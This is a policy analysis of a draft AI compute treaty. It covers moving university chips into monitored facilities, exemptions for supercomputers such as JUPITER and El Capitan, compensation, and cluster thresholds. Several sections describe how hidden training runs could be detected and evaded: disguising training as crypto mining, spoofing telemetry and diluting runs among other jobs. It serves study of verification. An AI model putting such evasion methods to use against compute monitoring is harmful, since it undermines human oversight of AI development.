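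The chips can be moved only after the required 14 days' notice and approval. Inspectors may watch the move and ask for records of everyone who handled the chips. Scher and colleagues expect that some countries will first have to build more data-centre space, so the receiving facility may not be ready. To simplify inspection, they also want facilities to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. University clusters usually mix the two, and a group whose software prepares images on ordinary processors before passing them to the GPUs would need both in the same place. According to the draft's commentary, separation may cause more inconvenience than it saves.

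Once the servers are running again, the researchers log in over a network. They may train any model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval, which would keep all 24 chips busy for about a month at half speed. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that training an image model with 325 million parameters takes four days on eight H100s, which is less than 3 × 10^21 FLOP even at full speed. Among the language models they tested, Pythia-2.8B needs about 5 × 10^21 FLOP and Pythia-6.9B about 1.2 × 10^22, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each of 300 billion tokens, so only the larger model would need approval. Since 17 per cent of the respondents trained models from scratch with fewer than a billion parameters, and most others adapted or ran existing models, few academic projects would reach the threshold on their own.

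A cluster could reach the compute threshold sooner by training several models to compare settings, because the draft's definition of a training run includes large-scale searches for the best settings. Training six full versions of Pythia-1B for such a comparison would take about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in total, and officials might treat all six as a single run.

Above the threshold, the imaging group has to disclose its code and data to the technical body's staff, who get supervised access, with a log of what they open and safeguards against copying. Inspectors may not carry storage devices out of the building, but the group must hand over copies of the model on request. The technical body can refuse the run if it considers its access to the data insufficient, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

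The group may also use only methods on an approved list, with a few small changes agreed beforehand. This is a modest burden for people who apply a standard method to new scans, but it prevents a computer science group from testing a new training method at that scale.

### What remote use would cost

Scher and colleagues reply that remote use is already common in cloud computing, and they are right about most researchers' daily work. The Graz cluster's most-used service, for example, lets people at partner institutions send requests to a language model without an account on the cluster. A student who logs in to a machine across campus would hardly notice if it were in another city.

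Confidential data is harder to move. Kitaeff and colleagues say universities keep their own clusters partly to comply with data sovereignty rules, which govern who may hold data and where. Many hospitals already entrust records to outside companies, so a contract and encryption may be enough for some projects. But the draft lets the technical body rerun a declared job to check that the operator described it truthfully, and a rerun needs the original data. Inspectors could therefore handle patient scans from a training run that was too small to need approval. The draft's detailed protections for health records apply to data from monitored training runs. Negotiators could extend them to reruns and require the technical body to use a sealed machine that the hospital can wipe afterwards.

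The volume of data seldom prevents an instrument from relying on remote computing. A microscope that produces ten terabytes a day needs a steady connection of just under one gigabit a second, which many research universities have. Remote computing fails when an instrument has to react at once, for example when a robot corrects its grip or a microscope uses its last image to choose the next one. A laboratory with such an instrument needs some chips beside it. The draft would let a new laboratory install 16 H100s' worth of chips there, if it could still buy them, but would take every chip from an existing laboratory that had slightly more. If owners could keep an exempt amount on site and surrender only the rest, this inconsistency would disappear and no one could exceed the general limit.

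Sharing already causes delays. One respondent to the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits grew much longer before conference deadlines. Participants in the National Science Foundation workshop complained that they lacked the administrator rights to set up shared machines as they needed. A group that gives up its own servers for a place in a large facility would face both problems unless the facility reserved chips for the group.

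Verification could slow the work further. The draft allows the technical body to limit the connections between chips, because training needs faster connections than running a finished model. Limits across a whole facility would hamper the small training runs that the draft leaves unrestricted. Inspectors could instead slow only the links between servers. Many academics would lose little, since 41 per cent of the survey's respondents could not run a job across several servers anyway.

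The cost to a university or small company depends on who pays the host. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of owning an eight-chip A100 server at under $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. Under the draft, owners would keep their chips and pay only for space, power and staff, so only part of that difference would apply. But 85 per cent of the survey's respondents had no cloud budget. A grant that paid for a server five years ago may have nothing left for monthly bills, and a group that cannot pay them would lose the use of chips it still owns.

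Small companies are especially worried about depending on a few hosts, because the obvious host may be a cloud company that competes with them. A fault, a price rise or an order to switch off unverified chips would also affect all of a host's tenants at once. The technical body can later require a country to consolidate its chips in even fewer places, so a laboratory might have to move twice. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues rejected an outside server even for their login system, because a long connection outage would have stopped new users from logging in. The treaty would impose a much larger dependence on outside hosts.

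### Compensation

Under the draft, a government could buy working chips or subsidise their electricity. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them for secret use. A university group without a cloud budget would probably benefit more from free hosting for the life of the servers than from a payment for old equipment.

Scher and colleagues do not work out how the US Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes, would apply to consolidation. The Supreme Court's decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) suggests that owners could be owed compensation even if they keep title to their chips. The Court held that the government had taken raisin growers' property by requiring them to hand over part of their crop, even though the growers kept a right to share in any proceeds. Public universities could probably claim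 compensation too, because the Court accepted in 1984 that the clause also protects state and local property against the federal government.

Courts normally award fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. That would leave out much of a laboratory's loss, such as the months without a working machine, the staff time spent moving software and a missed grant deadline. It would also buy little new hardware, since three used A100 servers are worth far less than the equipment needed to replace them. A treaty would also affect chip prices. American courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the government's own project, so experts would have to estimate what the chips would have sold for without a treaty.

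A rule that left the servers in place but restricted their use would be less likely to count as a taking, so it might cost the government less. The draft does not require compensation, so owners in other countries would depend on their own laws for it.

### The carve-outs for medicine and self-driving cars

The draft makes exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that the technical body's head considers safe. The body can permit some runs above the Strict Threshold under supervision and can presume approval for runs between the Monitored and Strict Thresholds. The United States and China can each veto an exception.

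The imaging group would still have to surrender its servers, because an exception covers only training. A presumption of approval would also help it little, since most of its models would be small enough to need no approval. When it did need approval, nothing in the draft suggests that the presumption would excuse it from disclosing its code and data.

A self-driving company might gain far more. It may want to train one large model on years of video, and the exception could determine whether its product is legal. The definition would therefore attract applicants with doubtful purposes. A model that finds tumours in scans is plainly medical technology, but a language model that answers doctors' questions may also write software and plan experiments. Article VIII of the draft, which covers research, offers a better test than the applicant's industry. It permits research on particular applications,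 including medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as the research does not advance general abilities. Inspectors could apply the same condition to the exceptions by testing the finished model on tasks outside its field.

### Accreditation, monitoring on site or shared facilities

The simplest relief for universities would be a higher threshold for accredited institutions. A threshold of 100 H100-equivalents that counted only capacity would clearly free four of the nine Australian institutions (Sydney, Western Australia, Adelaide and Swinburne). CSIRO, the national research agency, with 444 H100s, and the University of Melbourne would remain covered. But a cluster just below that threshold could complete a banned training run in about four months. Accreditation would also require governments to trust each other, which the draft assumes they do not. A state that wanted to cheat could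 accredit its own secret laboratory. A small company with the same chips as a university would also reasonably ask why it had to give them up.

Monitoring on site treats owners more equally and would solve most problems with hospital data and instruments, but there are many sites to monitor. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identifies 87 academic clusters in Germany. Not all would be covered, but the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors only a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide, by the draft's count. Resident inspectors would be excessive at this scale, since American nuclear plants have two each and the Graz cluster runs on the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff.

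Cameras, seals and power meters would be more proportionate. The draft's commentary also mentions chip-based monitoring that could be ready within months, though it would be less secure than a version that would take two to five years. The faster version might be too weak for a secret state project, but it seems good enough for 24 A100s, which would need more than eight years to reach the Strict Threshold.

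Shared public facilities need the fewest inspectors and require no change to the draft. New York's universities have started one, Empire AI, whose first phase has 96 H100s, according to CMSWire's *Universities Woefully Under Resourced for AI Research Fight for Change*. A public host has no commercial reason to exploit its tenants, and it can give small colleges access to equipment they could not afford.

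Formal access does not guarantee use, however. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading American research universities accounted for about 71 per cent of users on shared national resources between 2014 and 2023, and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Funding is also uncertain, since the award that funds ACCESS, the programme that allocates much of this time, ends in 2027. A laboratory that surrendered its servers to a public facility would need a reserved share of the machine and funding for as long as the obligation lasted.

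Shared facilities are therefore the best default for ordinary university work. On-site monitoring is better for hospitals, instruments that need an immediate response, and companies that cannot find a neutral host. This arrangement would cost more than moving everything into a few large data centres, but far fewer owners would have a good reason to hide their chips. A higher exemption threshold for accredited institutions would be hard to defend while these two options are available, because the largest unmonitored clusters would then belong to whichever owners a government chose to favour.

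## National supercomputers for weather, physics and weapons research

The draft treaty lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of covered chip clusters. It doesn't define "supercomputer" and makes no exception for machines that forecast the weather or simulate nuclear explosions.

Coverage would affect a large national centre differently from a university with three servers. A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally keep its machine in place, under monitoring. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to confirm that such a site does only non-AI work or permitted AI work. The training limits would not apply to physics simulations, however large, but a centre would have to declare its machine and give inspectors good evidence that its workloads were simulations. Since nobody proposes to move the largest machines, the dispute over them is about inspection.

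### Why 64-bit speed says little about AI

Supercomputer rankings normally compare speeds on 64-bit numbers. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, while a 16-bit number has about three. A weather program simulates the atmosphere in thousands of small time steps, and rounding errors can build up, so forecasting and physics have traditionally needed 64-bit numbers. Training an AI model involves adjusting billions of parameters by small, noisy amounts, which works well with 16 bits or even eight.

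A circuit that multiplies long numbers takes up much more of a chip than one for short numbers, so designers must choose how much space to give each. Nvidia's H100 performs up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second and 989 trillion 16-bit ones. The newer B200 is slower than the H100 at 64 bits but more than twice as fast at 16.

A machine can therefore lead the world at simulation and be fairly ordinary at AI. China's LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen with no GPUs, kept first place in the November ranking with 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second. TOP500 (2026), which compiles the ranking, also publishes a mixed-precision test, in which a machine does most of the arithmetic with shorter numbers and then corrects the result. LineShine reaches 7.92 exaflops on that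 test, only 3.6 times its speed in the main ranking. America's El Capitan, second in the main ranking, reaches 16.7 exaflops on the mixed-precision test, as IT-Online reports.

CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, was 24.4 times as fast on the same mixed-precision test as at 64 bits. TOP500's *El Capitan retains 1 as JUPITER becomes Europe's first exascale system* lists its mixed-precision score as 3.3 exaflops, which implies a 64-bit speed of about 0.135 exaflops. Japan's national machine, Fugaku, is more than three times as fast as CHIE-4 at 64 bits, but its maximum 16-bit speed is about a third below CHIE-4's mixed-precision score.

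### JUPITER, El Capitan and Fugaku

JUPITER, an open-science supercomputer at Jülich in western Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, each of which joins an H100-class GPU to an ordinary processor. Jülich's slides in RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025) give its AI speed as more than 40 exaflops at 8 bits, while ParTec, one of the companies that built the machine, quotes a theoretical figure of more than 90. The larger figure almost certainly relies on sparsity, the shortcut that the draft treaty excludes, because 24,000 H100s would reach about 47 exaflops without it and 95 with it.

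El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, simulates nuclear weapons. It has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, according to LLNL's *Reference Systems*. Each chip combines CPU cores and a GPU, and performs about 981 trillion 16-bit operations a second, almost as many as an H100.

Fugaku, in Kobe, belongs to the Japanese research institute RIKEN and has 158,976 processors and no GPUs. Its maximum speed is 0.537 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. The processors are four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so its 16-bit maximum is about 2.1 exaflops.

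| | JUPITER | El Capitan | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Open science and AI | Weapons simulation | Open science |
| Chips | About 24,000, with GPUs | 44,544, with GPUs | 158,976, without GPUs |
| Measured 64-bit speed, exaflops | 1.0 | 1.809 | 0.442 |
| Maximum 16-bit speed, exaflops | About 24 | About 44 | About 2.1 |
| H100-equivalents | 24,000 | 44,000 | 2,200 |
| Power during the 64-bit test, megawatts | 15.8 | 29.7 | 29.9 |

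The measured speeds and power figures come from TOP500, and the 16-bit speeds are calculated from the chips' ratings. Fugaku and El Capitan draw nearly the same power, but El Capitan has about 20 times the capacity for AI work. An intelligence agency could therefore learn almost nothing from the two sites' electricity supply about which one mattered more for AI.

The draft deals clearly with JUPITER and El Capitan but not with Fugaku. Fugaku has about 2,200 H100-equivalents, and the draft sets no single treatment for machines between 1,000 and 10,000. Moving it would mean dismantling a machine that engineers built together with its cooling and network, so the annex should allow it to stay where it is.

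It is also unclear whether Fugaku contains any AI chips. Its processors were not primarily for AI, but the draft also includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for it. The processors have high-bandwidth memory, which Scher and colleagues suggest as one marker of an AI chip. Each processor has 32 gigabytes, so 41 would exceed the draft's memory limit, although it would take about 1,170 to exceed the limit on speed.

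A definition broad enough to include Fugaku could also cover commercial data centres that run websites and payrolls on ordinary server processors. An annex might count ordinary processors only in machines above 100 H100-equivalents, or about 25 petaflops at 64 bits (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop). A machine of that size would need nearly eight months at half speed to reach the Strict Threshold, and most ordinary processors are poor at training.

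Scientific centres with small GPU machines would fare worst. The German Climate Computing Centre in Hamburg has a GPU extension with Grace Hopper chips, the same family as JUPITER's. TOP500 lists it at 6.75 petaflops, which is about 160 chips at JUPITER's speed per chip. The draft would move these chips to a larger facility, away from the centre's archive of climate data, but would let JUPITER keep about 150 times as many. On-site monitoring, which suits hospitals with confidential data, would also suit a climate centre because it keeps the chips near the data.

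### Half a day to a banned training run

On the draft's assumptions, JUPITER's 24,000 H100-class chips perform about 2.4 × 10^19 useful training operations a second. At that rate, JUPITER would pass the Monitored Threshold in seven minutes and the post-training limit in 70 minutes. It would reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 11.7 hours, compared with two years for the 16 H100s that anyone may keep.

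El Capitan would finish the training run in about 6.4 hours. Fugaku would need about 11 days at half its maximum 16-bit speed, a generous assumption for a machine without GPUs. Training across tens of thousands of chips is usually less efficient than the draft assumes, but JUPITER would still finish in about two and a half days at a fifth of the assumed speed.

A hidden training run would not need a whole supercomputer. A tenth of JUPITER could reach 10^24 FLOP in just under five days while the rest continued scientific work. All of El Capitan could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in a month, more than the level at which Biden's executive order required companies to report a model.

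A blanket exemption for science would therefore leave out machines that can break the training ban overnight.

### The case for leaving scientific machines out

Supporters of an exemption can point out that weather services use these machines for storm warnings, and that researchers use them to study the climate, new materials and disease. El Capitan also has a role in arms control. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* traces the machine to a programme that has kept the weapons stockpile reliable without such tests since then. If a treaty made simulation difficult, some officials would probably argue for resuming nuclear tests.

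Supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking are also easy to find, because it publishes each machine's site, chip type and often its power draw. The November list has 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones, according to Xinhua. Owners choose whether to enter, so the ranking is a poor guide to supercomputers that governments don't want to advertise. Chinese centres have entered few machines in recent years, and when LineShine appeared in June, it was the first Chinese machine to lead the list since 2017.

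It also shows how loose the word "supercomputer" is. Eagle, a Microsoft cloud system built from H100s, ranked seventh in June, and a machine owned by the Italian energy company Eni ranked sixth. If a treaty exempted supercomputers by name, Microsoft could claim the exemption for a data centre full of AI chips.

Scientific centres also keep logs of the jobs they run. Researchers submit jobs to a queue, and scheduling software decides when and where each one runs. LLNL lists 11,424 of El Capitan's 11,520 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) as set aside for such jobs. The logs can show who ran a job, how many nodes it used and for how long. They don't reliably show what the program did, and a government that wanted to deceive inspectors could edit them.

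Finally, a few public agencies own most of the largest scientific machines, so inspectors would have few sites to visit and few owners to persuade. This makes monitoring easier, as do the machines' known locations and job logs, but these are hardly reasons to forgo monitoring. Only the machines' public benefit supports an exemption, and only if monitoring would interrupt valuable work.

The draft requires operators to switch off chips when inspectors can't confirm what they are doing. A physicist can wait a week for a dispute to end, but a weather service has to produce several forecasts a day. Negotiators could let a forecasting centre keep running its regular forecasts during a dispute, on a fixed set of nodes that inspectors have already checked, while everything else on the machine stops.

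An exemption could also harm the centres it was meant to protect. New AI chips could go only to declared facilities, so an undeclared centre might have no lawful way to get new GPUs. More centres will need GPUs in future. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, expects a successor to Fugaku around 2030, and RIKEN has chosen Nvidia GPUs for it. In November, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reported on Lux, a new US Department of Energy machine built with AMD's MI355X, a GPU that AMD sells largely for AI.

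### Weather and science centres now train AI

Exempting these centres was easier to justify when they only ran simulations. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a weather model published in 2023, learned from decades of past weather instead of calculating the physics of the atmosphere. Its developers trained it for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Each chip performs up to 275 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the training took at most 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1.1 × 10^22 if the chips averaged half their maximum speed.

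The lower figure is just above the draft's Monitored Threshold and about a hundredth of the Strict Threshold. JUPITER could do the same amount of training in under eight minutes. A weather centre training such a model would need approval but should have little trouble getting it. The draft explicitly encourages research on climate modelling, and its exceptions for safe activities could be extended to weather. GraphCast's training data came from a public archive, so showing it to inspectors would reveal no secrets. The list of approved methods would be more of a nuisance because weather researchers are still trying out new designs, though they could test these in smaller runs.

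AI forecasting may make some centres less dependent on large machines. Once trained, GraphCast can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, and a weather service could keep that chip under the 16-H100 exemption. GraphCast still needs an accurate description of the current weather to start from, which weather centres produce with conventional programs on supercomputers.

Exempting these supercomputers is difficult because they also train general AI models. insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025) presents JUPITER as a machine for both simulation and training the largest AI models. Slides published by ECMWF, the European weather centre, list 33 leading projects for the machine, three of which concern weather or climate. They also describe an "AI Factory" at Jülich that helps start-ups and established companies in fields from healthcare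 to finance.

Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, runs forecasts for the Swiss weather service. In 2025, Swiss universities and the centre that operates Alps released Apertus, an open language model that they had trained on it. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At six operations per parameter for each token, that took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about six times the draft's Strict Threshold. The developers had no bad intentions and published their methods, but if a treaty had exempted Alps as a weather machine, nobody would have checked a training run well above that threshold.

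### Telling a simulation from a training run

If supercomputers were exempted based on their use, a government could disguise a secret AI project as climate research unless inspectors checked. An exemption with such checks amounts to a lighter form of inspection. How light it can be depends on whether outsiders can recognise AI training without reading the programs and data, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as an open research question.

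Two years later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) gave an encouraging answer in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Rahman works at MIRI, whose treaty would need such a tool. The paper's classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report and software can collect every second, none of which shows the program or its data. The readings cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out.

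The classifier is a random forest, in which 400 decision trees each sort the readings through a series of simple tests and then vote. It can recognise training partly because of the energy involved. A chip running a model passes data through it once, but a chip training a model must also work backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. Training also produces regular patterns in power and memory use that are hard to remove without slowing it down.

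Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 ran existing models and 185 did other work, including 65 runs of scientific programs such as simulations of bodies attracting each other. The classifier correctly classified 98.2 per cent of undisguised runs. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the others as training.

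They then spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier, retraining it after each. In the second round, they disguised training as cryptocurrency mining or as a fast Fourier transform, a routine common in physics programs. The existing classifier caught between 20 and 95 per cent of these runs, depending on the method. After retraining on the other disguises, it caught 80 to 100 per cent of runs disguised by a method it had not seen. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the attacker could study the classifier's inner workings and the attack was new to it.

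Disguised training on several GPUs at once was much easier to detect, at 99.6 per cent or more. That helps with monitoring supercomputers, because a training run needs thousands of chips to reach 10^24 FLOP quickly.

But the classifier is reliable only if its readings are accurate. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a dishonest customer, who rents chips but doesn't control the underlying system, from a dishonest operator, who does control it. At an open centre such as Jülich, staff could use the classifier now to catch a researcher who had disguised training as a simulation. But a government that is cheating on its own machine can feed the inspectors false readings. To prevent this, the chips would need a tamper-resistant way to report their readings, a secure channel to the inspectors and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are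 secure enough against a state.

The tests also used at most eight GPUs in one node, while JUPITER has about 6,000 nodes with four GPUs each, and they did not include a full weather program running across thousands of chips. When trained on data from eight of the nine GPU models, the classifier recognised AI training on the ninth at least 99 per cent of the time, but all nine were made by Nvidia. Researchers would have to collect new data before it could identify workloads on El Capitan's AMD chips or Fugaku's processors.

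False alarms would be a practical problem. The classifier uses 30 seconds of readings at a time. If it were applied to every chip in JUPITER separately, it would make about 69 million classifications a day, and a 3 per cent error rate would produce about two million false alarms. Inspectors could greatly reduce that number by combining the readings for a whole job. But if a physics program resembled training, it would set off the alarm every time, and inspectors would have to examine it once and record it as harmless.

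If a centre lawfully trains weather models, the classifier would correctly report training, but inspectors would still need to know how much took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes compute accounting, in which an operator shows that declared and verified jobs left too little of a machine's capacity for a violation. The paper rates the method's feasibility as medium and puts its preparation time at less than a year.

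A supercomputer's accounts would have to count chip-hours instead of operations. El Capitan reaches 17.4 petaflops on a test that resembles many real simulations, about 1 per cent of its speed on the standard test, because its chips spend most of their time waiting for data. If its accounts counted only operations, the machine would appear almost unused during a genuine simulation. Accounts in chip-hours would still have to be very accurate, because JUPITER could complete about 750 banned runs in a year, and an unexplained 1 per cent of its time would be enough for seven.

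Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguising a very large training run would waste too much computing to be worthwhile. That argument is less persuasive for a run of 10^24 FLOP on a national supercomputer. Hiding a half-day run on JUPITER among 20 times as much other work would stretch it to about ten days, a delay that a determined government would surely accept. The classifier would probably detect the run, since it caught 87 to 100 per cent of runs in this category, but inspectors could not rely on the wasted computing to deter anyone.

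Researchers are also looking for measurements that don't depend on the chip's own reports. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) analyses the electric current that feeds a GPU, in five-second stretches. One of its methods, from Gargiulo and Kulp, separates AI from non-AI work, and then separates training from running finished models. An outside sensor would be harder for an operator to falsify in software, and could in principle work with other makers' chips. Measuring current would suit a weather service particularly well, because it repeats much the same forecast every few hours, so a change in the pattern should stand out. A research centre with hundreds of different programs would be harder to check this way.

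### Secret work at weapons laboratories

If an alarm went off at a weapons laboratory, inspectors could not simply ask to see what the computer was running. El Capitan, in LLNL's Secure Computing Facility, mainly runs classified programs, while a smaller sister machine, Tuolumne, does unclassified science, according to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*. The classified programs contain information about nuclear weapon design. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States from helping countries without nuclear weapons acquire them, so inspectors from most countries could not read these programs even if American officials were willing.

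The laboratory also does AI work. Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) reports that officials at the dedication ceremony presented the $600 million machine as serving national security and broader science. The laboratory would be one of the best places for a government to train a forbidden model in secret, because it has guards, cleared staff and the computing capacity of 44,000 H100s.

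Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. The draft's lighter checks for sensitive sites are partly meant for them, but it still requires evidence that the chips are not doing dangerous AI work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites could weaken the treaty if countries saw them as unfair. For example, a country without nuclear weapons might well object to having inspectors in its weather centre if Livermore had none.

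Exempting a small secret quota of chips would not help much. If each nuclear power could keep 1,000 H100-equivalents unmonitored, it could finish a banned training run in twelve days. Yet the quota would have only about a fortieth of El Capitan's computing power and be of little use for the work El Capitan does now. An unlimited military exemption would be worse, because China and the United States could each label any data centre as military.

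Arms control has some precedents for checking a site without seeing its secrets. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors watched the exits of former missile factories. They could weigh vehicles and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. Similar monitoring of a data centre would cover its power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think this would give clues but probably not enough assurance without cameras, chip-based checks or inspectors. That seems right for El Capitan, since a simulation and a training run could draw similar amounts of power for hours.

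A sealed monitor inside the laboratory could go further by running a classifier and reporting only whether it had found large-scale training. It would resemble the "information barriers" that American, Russian and international engineers began working on in the 1990s for nuclear warheads. Those instruments would measure a warhead but show inspectors only whether it passed the test. Governments never put them into routine use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) has a similar goal and proposes ways to prove facts about a computing job without direct access to its code or data.

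The laboratory would worry that the monitor was a spying device, and the inspectors would worry that the laboratory had tampered with it. To address both concerns, the two sides could build several identical monitors together, install one at random and take another apart. Even a monitor that worked as agreed would handle sensitive information. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving, but they also cite researchers who recovered a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Detailed measurements of current might likewise reveal something about a weapons program. A laboratory would have good reason to prefer a monitor that takes only one reading a second, and to insist that the raw readings stay in the building.

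Verifiers could also monitor the data that crosses the facility's boundary. MIRI describes a design in which a device on every outside cable records and encrypts the traffic and sends the verifiers only a short fingerprint of it. They can later ask the owner to resend the same inputs and compare the fingerprints. This would make it harder to bring in instructions for a secret job or take out a trained model. It would help less at a laboratory that already held the training data and intended to use the model in the same building.

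The draft also lets inspectors restrict the precision of a chip's arithmetic. Limiting El Capitan to 64-bit arithmetic would allow most of its traditional weapons simulation to continue. It would slow a banned run about 30-fold but not prevent it, because the machine is so large that it could still perform 10^24 operations in a little over eight days at half its maximum 64-bit speed. The restriction would also hamper newer simulation programs that save time by using shorter numbers, and no one has shown that a state in control of the hardware could not bypass it.

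The most workable compromise would probably combine several of these measures. LLNL could move its AI training to Tuolumne or another unclassified machine, where inspectors could see more. Any large training run on El Capitan would then be a violation, which would make a sealed monitor's task much simpler, and a limit on precision would give the monitor days instead of hours to raise the alarm. China would have to accept the same arrangement for its own weapons laboratories. The laboratories would lose the freedom to train large models on secret data, which they may value highly. If they refused, the other side would have to decide whether to trust a treaty that left tens of thousands of advanced chips where it could not inspect them.

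## What a line at eight chips, or one, would require

People who keep two or three fast graphics cards at home would be harder to find than El Capitan, whose location is well known, because no one has a list of them. A treaty would cover them only if its line fell well below 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues accept that the line may have to fall, perhaps to eight. Their search timetable gives "Never" as the date for finding clusters the size of a single H100, the smallest size it lists.

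### What the two lines would cover

A line at eight chips would let a laboratory keep one standard server of eight H100s. On the draft's assumptions, that server would need about 15 days to reach the Monitored Threshold, nearly five months to reach the limit on further training of existing models, and four years to reach the Strict Threshold. A single H100 would take eight times as long.

The table shows how many chips it would take to exceed each line if negotiators lowered the memory limit in proportion, to 640 gigabytes for the eight-chip line and 80 gigabytes for the one-chip line.

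| Hardware | Number that exceeds a line of eight | Number that exceeds a line of one |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 9 | 2 |
| A100 with 80 GB | 9 | 2 |
| RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | 7 | 1 |
| RTX 5090 | 19 | 3 |
| RTX 5080 | 36 | 5 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 41 | 6 |
| RTX 5070 | 54 | 7 |

A line at eight chips would still mainly affect institutions and businesses, including an internet café with 41 mid-range gaming PCs. A line at one would cover many private individuals. A former home cryptocurrency miner who still has six 24-gigabyte RTX 3090s would be well over it. The owner of a single desktop with 128 gigabytes of shared memory would be too, if shared memory counts. Because chips in the same place count together, seven friends who brought their RTX 5070 PCs to one house for a weekend of games would have a covered cluster while the machines were there.

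No public count of these owners seems to exist, so any estimate is rough. Scher and colleagues model cluster sizes with a Pareto distribution, in which small clusters vastly outnumber large ones. If halving the line doubled the number of clusters covered, a line at eight chips would cover twice as many as a line at 16, and a line at one would cover 16 times as many. The estimate for one chip is probably too low, because the model is based on data about AI supercomputers, which leaves out workstations and gaming PCs.

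The 187 American universities in the country's top research category give some sense of scale. If each had five buildings that held between eight and 16 H100-equivalents, a line at eight would add about 900 sites, which is more than the number of nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors. If each also had 50 places with between one and eight, a line at one would add another 9,000 or more. Fifty is a plausible guess because the typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues could use four GPUs, and four cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each have more in total than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. Companies would add to both totals, and homes would add mostly to the second.

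### Which searches still work

As clusters shrink, the methods for finding them stop working in a fairly regular order. The table shows how Scher and colleagues rate each method for a government searching its own territory, by cluster size in H100-equivalents. A dash means they do not rate the method as useful at that size.

| Method | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Somewhat | – | – | – |
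| Electricity data | Somewhat | – | – | – | – |
| Sales records | Very | Very | Somewhat | Somewhat | – |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat | – |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat | – |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | – |
| Location tracking through firmware | – | – | Somewhat | Somewhat | – |
| Mandatory reporting | Very | Very | Very | Very | – |
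| Payment or storage for chips | – | Somewhat | Very | Very | – |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Somewhat | Very | Very | – |
| Sting operations | – | – | Very | Very | – |

The table has no column for eight chips, but a method that fails at 16 is unlikely to work at eight. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts, less than many electric car chargers. Even if a meter picked up the load, an official would not know what caused it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study measures how often such a test would raise a false alarm. Cloud companies' billing records are a better source, but they don't cover chips that people keep on their own premises.

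Sales records would still be of some use with a line at eight chips, because H100s usually come in servers from a few large makers. If the records showed that a firm had bought two servers, an official could ask to see both. With a line at one chip, the records would often end with the first buyer, because gaming cards are sold through thousands of shops and then resold privately. Smuggled chips have false records or none. Between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illicitly. In lots of nine, they would form between 11,000 and 111,000 clusters just above a line of eight.

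Stings catch only people who want to trade, so they would miss anyone who bought chips before the treaty and never sells. An undercover officer who offers nine H100s for cash may well meet a smuggler, but one who offers three RTX 5090s will mostly meet gamers. Sovereignty would make it hard for governments to run stings in other countries, so they would rely more on informants, whom Scher and colleagues rate as very useful for international checks even at 16 chips. Several colleagues and a technician will usually know about nine chips in a laboratory, but only the household may know about three cards in a bedroom, so informing at that scale would mean spouses and flatmates reporting each other.

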